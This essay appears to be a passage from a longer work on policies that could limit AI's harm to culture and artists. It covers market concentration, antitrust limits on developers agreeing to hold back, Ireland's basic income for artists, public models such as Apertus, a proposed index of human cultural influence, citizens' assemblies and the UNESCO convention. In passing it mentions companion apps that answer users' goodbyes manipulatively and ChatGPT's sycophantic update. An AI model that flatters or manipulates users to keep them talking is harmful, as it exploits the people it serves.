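Regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. If four AI developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. If the two smallest merge, it rises to 3,400. If the largest developer buys a music streaming service, the index doesn't change in either market, although the developer can now put its own songs in the service's playlists.

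Carvalho therefore suggests also measuring how much of the economy one person or company controls. In his example, an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion in total but has a claim to only about 30% of their profits. A regulator that looked at one market at a time could miss this concentration of control.

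Breaking up such a group would make it easier for customers to leave a developer that overcharged them or distorted its answers, but it wouldn't make anyone pay for the harm to displaced creators. A studio that can choose among ten cheap models has more reason to dismiss its writers than one with a single expensive supplier.

### When developers agree to hold back

The two chatbot companies that gained nothing when both added endless personalised novels could agree to drop the feature. Each would still be tempted to bring it back alone, so they would need a way to catch and punish cheating. A third company outside the agreement could also take users from both by offering the novels.

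Such an agreement could also be illegal. American courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output almost automatically, and a promise not to sell something readers want closely resembles a limit on output. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of fashion designers whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. In 1978, it rejected engineers' claim that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

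Congress can make exceptions to antitrust law. In 1990 it gave the television industry a three-year exemption so that broadcasters could discuss guidelines on violence, and the three largest networks announced joint standards in 1992. European law is more flexible because it allows some agreements that restrict competition if they benefit consumers enough. In 1999, the European Commission approved an agreement by manufacturers to stop making the least efficient washing machines, partly because buyers would save on electricity.

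By that standard, developers would probably have a better case for agreeing to end manipulative replies to users' goodbyes than to withhold AI novels. Users who stayed on companion apps didn't do so because they enjoyed those replies, whereas many readers of AI novels presumably like them. A narrow agreement would also be safer, because meetings about restraint would give developers a chance to raise prices together, as Carvalho's scenario requires. A regulator could reduce that danger by attending the meetings and publishing the agreement.

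### Paying artists to carry on

Public funding can keep artists at work without changing what developers do. Ireland has tested this in an unusually good experiment with a basic income for artists. According to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Pilot Research Scheme 2022*, the idea came from a taskforce on how the arts could recover from the pandemic, and artists applied in April and May 2022.

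More than 8,000 eligible artists applied for Ireland's basic income scheme, and the government chose about a quarter of them at random (Ronald, 2026, *Ireland is paying artists a basic income in a pioneering scheme*). Those chosen received €325 a week for three years, later extended by six months. They paid tax on the money but didn't have to produce anything for it.

RTÉ's *Minister publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts* adds that researchers surveyed about 1,000 artists who didn't get the payment. Sanders and Piggott (2026), two policy researchers at King's College London, praise the trial's rigour in *What happens when you give artists free money?*. The government paid participants hundreds of euros to complete surveys, and very few dropped out.

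The payment increased artistic work. According to Big Issue's report on the two-year results, recipients spent 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the comparison group and completed 3.9 more works on average. They also rated their life satisfaction at about 7 out of 10, compared with 6 in the comparison group.

The financial results are harder to interpret. Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* summarises a cost-benefit study by the consultancy Alma Economics, which found that society gained €1.39 for every €1 of net public cost. Adding up the study's yearly figures gives these totals:

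| Benefit, 2023–2025 | Value |
|---|---|
| Artists' wellbeing | €79.9 million |
| Value to audiences | €16.9 million |
| Extra earnings from art | €21.8 million |
| Change in earnings from other work | −€19.2 million |
| Tax on extra earnings | €0.9 million |
| Total | €100.4 million |

The benefits exceed the net cost of about €72 million only because they include a value for artists' wellbeing. Without it, the return falls to about €0.28 per €1. Artists' welfare matters in itself, so this doesn't make the scheme a failure. But for anyone who wants public money to give audiences more human culture, the €16.9 million is the main figure to consider.

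The headline earnings figures also don't match the yearly ones. The government says recipients earned over €500 more a month from art and about €280 less from other work. Spread over 2,000 people and 36 months, the table's totals come to about €300 more from art and €270 less from other work. Tax may explain part of the difference. The table's totals leave a very small net gain of €36 a month.

A New York programme that gave 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months had a different result. In *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model*, Noonan and Woronkowicz (2026) found that recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art and 2.4 fewer on other work, but earned less from both. The programme chose recipients by a lottery that gave disadvantaged artists better odds, so Noonan and Woronkowicz compared recipients with similar applicants who had missed out. This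 provides weaker evidence than a simple random draw would have.

They interpret the result with the economist David Throsby's model, in which artists prefer making art to better-paid work but have to cover their living costs. Suppose an artist works 40 hours a week and needs $700. Art pays her $10 an hour and office work pays $25. She can spend 20 hours on art, because 20 × $10 + 20 × $25 = $700. If she also receives a payment of $225 a week, she can spend 35 hours on art. Her earnings fall to $475, and the payment makes up the rest.

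The model explains the shift towards art and the fall in total earnings. But in the model, the artist's income from art rises from $200 to $350, whereas New York's artists earned less from art. They may have used their freedom to turn down commercial jobs in favour of work that paid little or nothing. If so, the programme reduced the market's influence over what they made, which is a benefit to anyone worried about distortion.

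Neither programme gives a client a reason to hire an illustrator instead of using an image generator. The Irish results also can't show whether a basic income makes up for losses to AI, because artists in both groups faced the same technology. Comparing the payment's effects on illustrators and dancers would help, since image generators compete much more directly with illustrators.

### One place for every five applicants

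Ireland has now made the payment a continuing scheme. *‘Enormous distress’ among current arts income recipients after new scheme announcement* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that 2,000 artists receive the same €325 a week for three years, followed by three months of smaller payments. They are then ineligible for the next three-year cycle. Payments to artists in the pilot were due to end in February 2026, months before the new ones began, and a group of recipients said they could no longer afford their rent.

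More than 10,000 people applied for the new scheme, according to The Journal's *Four of five applicants for Basic Income for the Arts scheme*, and the first 750 successful applicants were due to hear in October. Paying all 10,000 would cost about €169 million a year before tax receipts and welfare savings, more than the roughly €140 million Ireland's Arts Council received for 2026.

The lottery is fair, but it gives a teenager little reason to spend ten years learning the violin. A guaranteed payment would give her more reason, though it would also attract people who wouldn't otherwise have become artists. Sanders and Piggott point out that the scheme's results could then change, because it would be paying a different group of people.

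Carvalho questions whether artists could rely on public money. Wealthy people accepted public education and welfare partly because they needed healthy, skilled workers and feared strikes. If AI does the work, they may see no reason to pay for a basic income. Revenue from wage taxes would also shrink as more people needed help, and countries without their own AI industry would struggle to tax developers based abroad. Income for artists would then depend on whether voters still had enough power to demand it.

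### Models that the public owns

Governments that own AI models don't need to sell advertisements or keep users talking. Carvalho wants countries to develop their own AI mainly to reduce their dependence on American companies. When he wrote in January 2025, Denmark, India, Japan, France and other countries were building models suited to their own languages and cultures. The Danish, Indian and Japanese projects he lists rely on chips or help from the American company Nvidia, so owning a model doesn't make a country fully independent.

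Switzerland has shown that a public model can follow different rules. In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, left out websites that had opted out of AI training, and published the model, its training data and their methods. Apertus compared well with other fully open models but was far behind the best commercial ones. Most people may therefore never use it, and if so, the way it was built will do little to change culture.

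Public projects can also investigate questions that companies have little reason to answer openly. Norway's National Library and its university partners trained Norwegian models with and without copyrighted works. Newspapers and books together improved the models on a range of tests, but fiction may have made them worse. These results are useful evidence for setting payments, though novelists might earn nothing under a scheme that paid for improvements on such tests.

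A public model changes the incentive to distort culture much more than the incentive to displace people. A free story generator that complies with every opt-out can still take a novelist's readers. A public model also gives the government influence over what the model writes, which voters might welcome under one government and regret under the next.

### Measuring human influence

Most of these remedies rely on people noticing that something is wrong and asking for help. *Memetic Capture* questions whether they will. "Memetic capture" is its term for a process in which AI takes over making, selecting and passing on culture, culture stops mainly serving people, and people can no longer tell that this has happened. The paper therefore proposes measuring people's influence over culture and acting before they lose it.

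Its index has four parts, each running from 0 to 1:

index = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D

The weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1. P (production) is 1 minus AI works' share of the time people spend on culture, weighted by art form. S (selection) is the share of content-selection decisions that humans meaningfully oversee, weighted by each channel's reach. R (participation) is the share of people's interaction time that they spend with one another rather than with AI. D (diversity) is the variety of AI works divided by the variety of human works, capped at 1.

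The paper measures variety with Shannon entropy, which is highest when works are spread evenly among categories:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each category's share. If human works are divided equally among four languages, their entropy is 2. If 70% of AI works are in one language and 10% are in each of the others, their entropy is about 1.36, so D is about 0.68.

The rest of an invented country's figures might look like this:

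| Part | What researchers find | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Production | AI has 10% of music listening and 30% of video viewing, weighted equally | 0.80 |
| Selection | People oversee 90% of choices at a broadcaster reaching 2 million, and 5% at an app reaching 8 million | 0.22 |
| Participation | People spend 18 hours a week with one another and 2 with AI | 0.90 |
| Diversity | AI works favour one of four languages | 0.68 |

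With equal weights, the index is 0.65. If selection gets a weight of 0.7 and the other parts get 0.1 each, the index falls to 0.39. If participation gets the 0.7 instead, the index rises to 0.80. The same country can therefore appear to be in serious trouble or doing well, depending on who chooses the weights.

The separate scores are more useful than the total, but they have problems. Suppose 70% of a country's human works are in Welsh and 10% are in each of three other languages, while 70% of its AI works are in English and 10% are in each of three other languages, including Welsh. Both sets have the same entropy, so the country gets a perfect score for diversity even though English has replaced Welsh as the main language in the AI works. The production score also requires someone to identify AI works, including those whose makers hide their use of AI. A human-made advertisement that frightens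 people into playing a game counts as human influence just as a good novel does.

A large fall in any one score within a year would trigger a review, and developers would have to show that their systems had not caused it. If the threshold is a fall of more than 5 percentage points, a country whose score falls 4 points every year would never trigger a review, even after losing 40 points in a decade. The paper argues that cultural harm couldn't spread undetected for longer than the review period, but its proof covers only falls large enough to trigger a review. A fixed minimum for each score would catch the slow decline.

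### Assemblies with binding powers

*Memetic Capture* proposes that citizens, rather than officials, choose the weights and triggers. Permanent assemblies would draw their members by lot, with guaranteed places for groups such as Indigenous peoples and linguistic minorities. They would issue binding instructions to regulators, and courts could review those instructions for violations of basic rights. Carvalho also favours choosing people by lot, but he would put them directly into the legislature, where they would owe nothing to donors. He accepts that they would have less expertise than professional politicians and thinks AI could make up for it. Relying on AI would create a conflict of interest if it came from a company they were trying to restrain.

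Ireland's citizens' assemblies have been advisory. One recommended legalising abortion, but voters made the decision in a 2018 referendum. A binding assembly would be harder to ignore, but voters couldn't remove its members if they disliked its decisions. Reserved seats also require someone to decide who speaks for a culture. *Memetic Capture* recognises the danger of freezing a community's identity or letting an organised group take over its seats.

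Regulators would turn the assemblies' instructions into standards for AI products. Communities could refuse to let developers train on their cultural materials, and outside auditors would check how varied the training data were. Companion apps couldn't exploit loneliness to keep people talking. Developers in creative fields would have to keep human work economically viable by sharing licensing revenue. This rule is hard to apply to one developer at a time, because a songwriter's income depends on what all developers do, as well as on fashion and the economy.

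The greatest danger is that governments could use these powers to control expression. An instruction to respect a community's values could lead a regulator to block stories about gay couples or criticism of a religion. Courts could prevent this only if they were independent and the constitution protected such speech. Limiting the assemblies to product design, payment and disclosure would be much safer, because a rule about how a chatbot responds to a goodbye, for example, doesn't affect which opinions it can express. But this limit would leave more of the drift in values unaddressed.

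### Delay and departure

An assembly that works in 18-month cycles couldn't have responded in time to ChatGPT's sycophantic update, which OpenAI began to withdraw within days. *Memetic Capture* addresses this delay by requiring approval before a company launches a new class of cultural product. It shows that a product can do no harm while it waits for approval, but waiting also delays any benefits. Waiting is also easier for OpenAI than for a three-person company with a new kind of interactive comic, so a system meant to protect culture could strengthen the large firms that Carvalho fears.

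Countries with strict standards may also lose products to countries with looser ones. Suppose it costs a developer $20 million to meet a country's standards, and the country's million users bring in $10 million. The developer will leave, and some users will find a way to use its product anyway. If ten such countries accept one another's approvals, the developer can spend the $20 million once and keep $100 million in revenue, so it has good reason to stay.

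The paper proposes a transnational body that would monitor the index worldwide and recommend temporary bans on risky products. Votes would reflect cultural diversity rather than wealth or strength in AI. This would give small cultures more protection, but the countries where most developers are based would have little reason to join.

### What the UNESCO convention can enforce

In 2005, members of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, adopted the Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions by 148 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel voting against it. More than 150 countries and the European Union have joined the treaty, but the United States hasn't.

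The convention treats books, films and music as carriers of identity and meaning as well as goods for sale. It recognises a country's right to support its own culture through subsidies, public broadcasting and similar measures, a right that covers policies such as Ireland's payments to artists. Members report on their policies every four years, and a fund financed by voluntary contributions pays for projects in poorer countries.

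The convention has very little power to make anyone comply. Members that disagree can negotiate or ask for mediation. One of them may also be able to start conciliation, but the other only has to consider the resulting proposal in good faith, and members can opt out of conciliation when they join. The convention also leaves members' obligations under other treaties unchanged. China mentioned it when the United States challenged Chinese restrictions on imported books, films and music at the World Trade Organization, but lost most of that case in 2009. An Irish minister can cite the convention to defend paying musicians, but not to make an American developer pay them.
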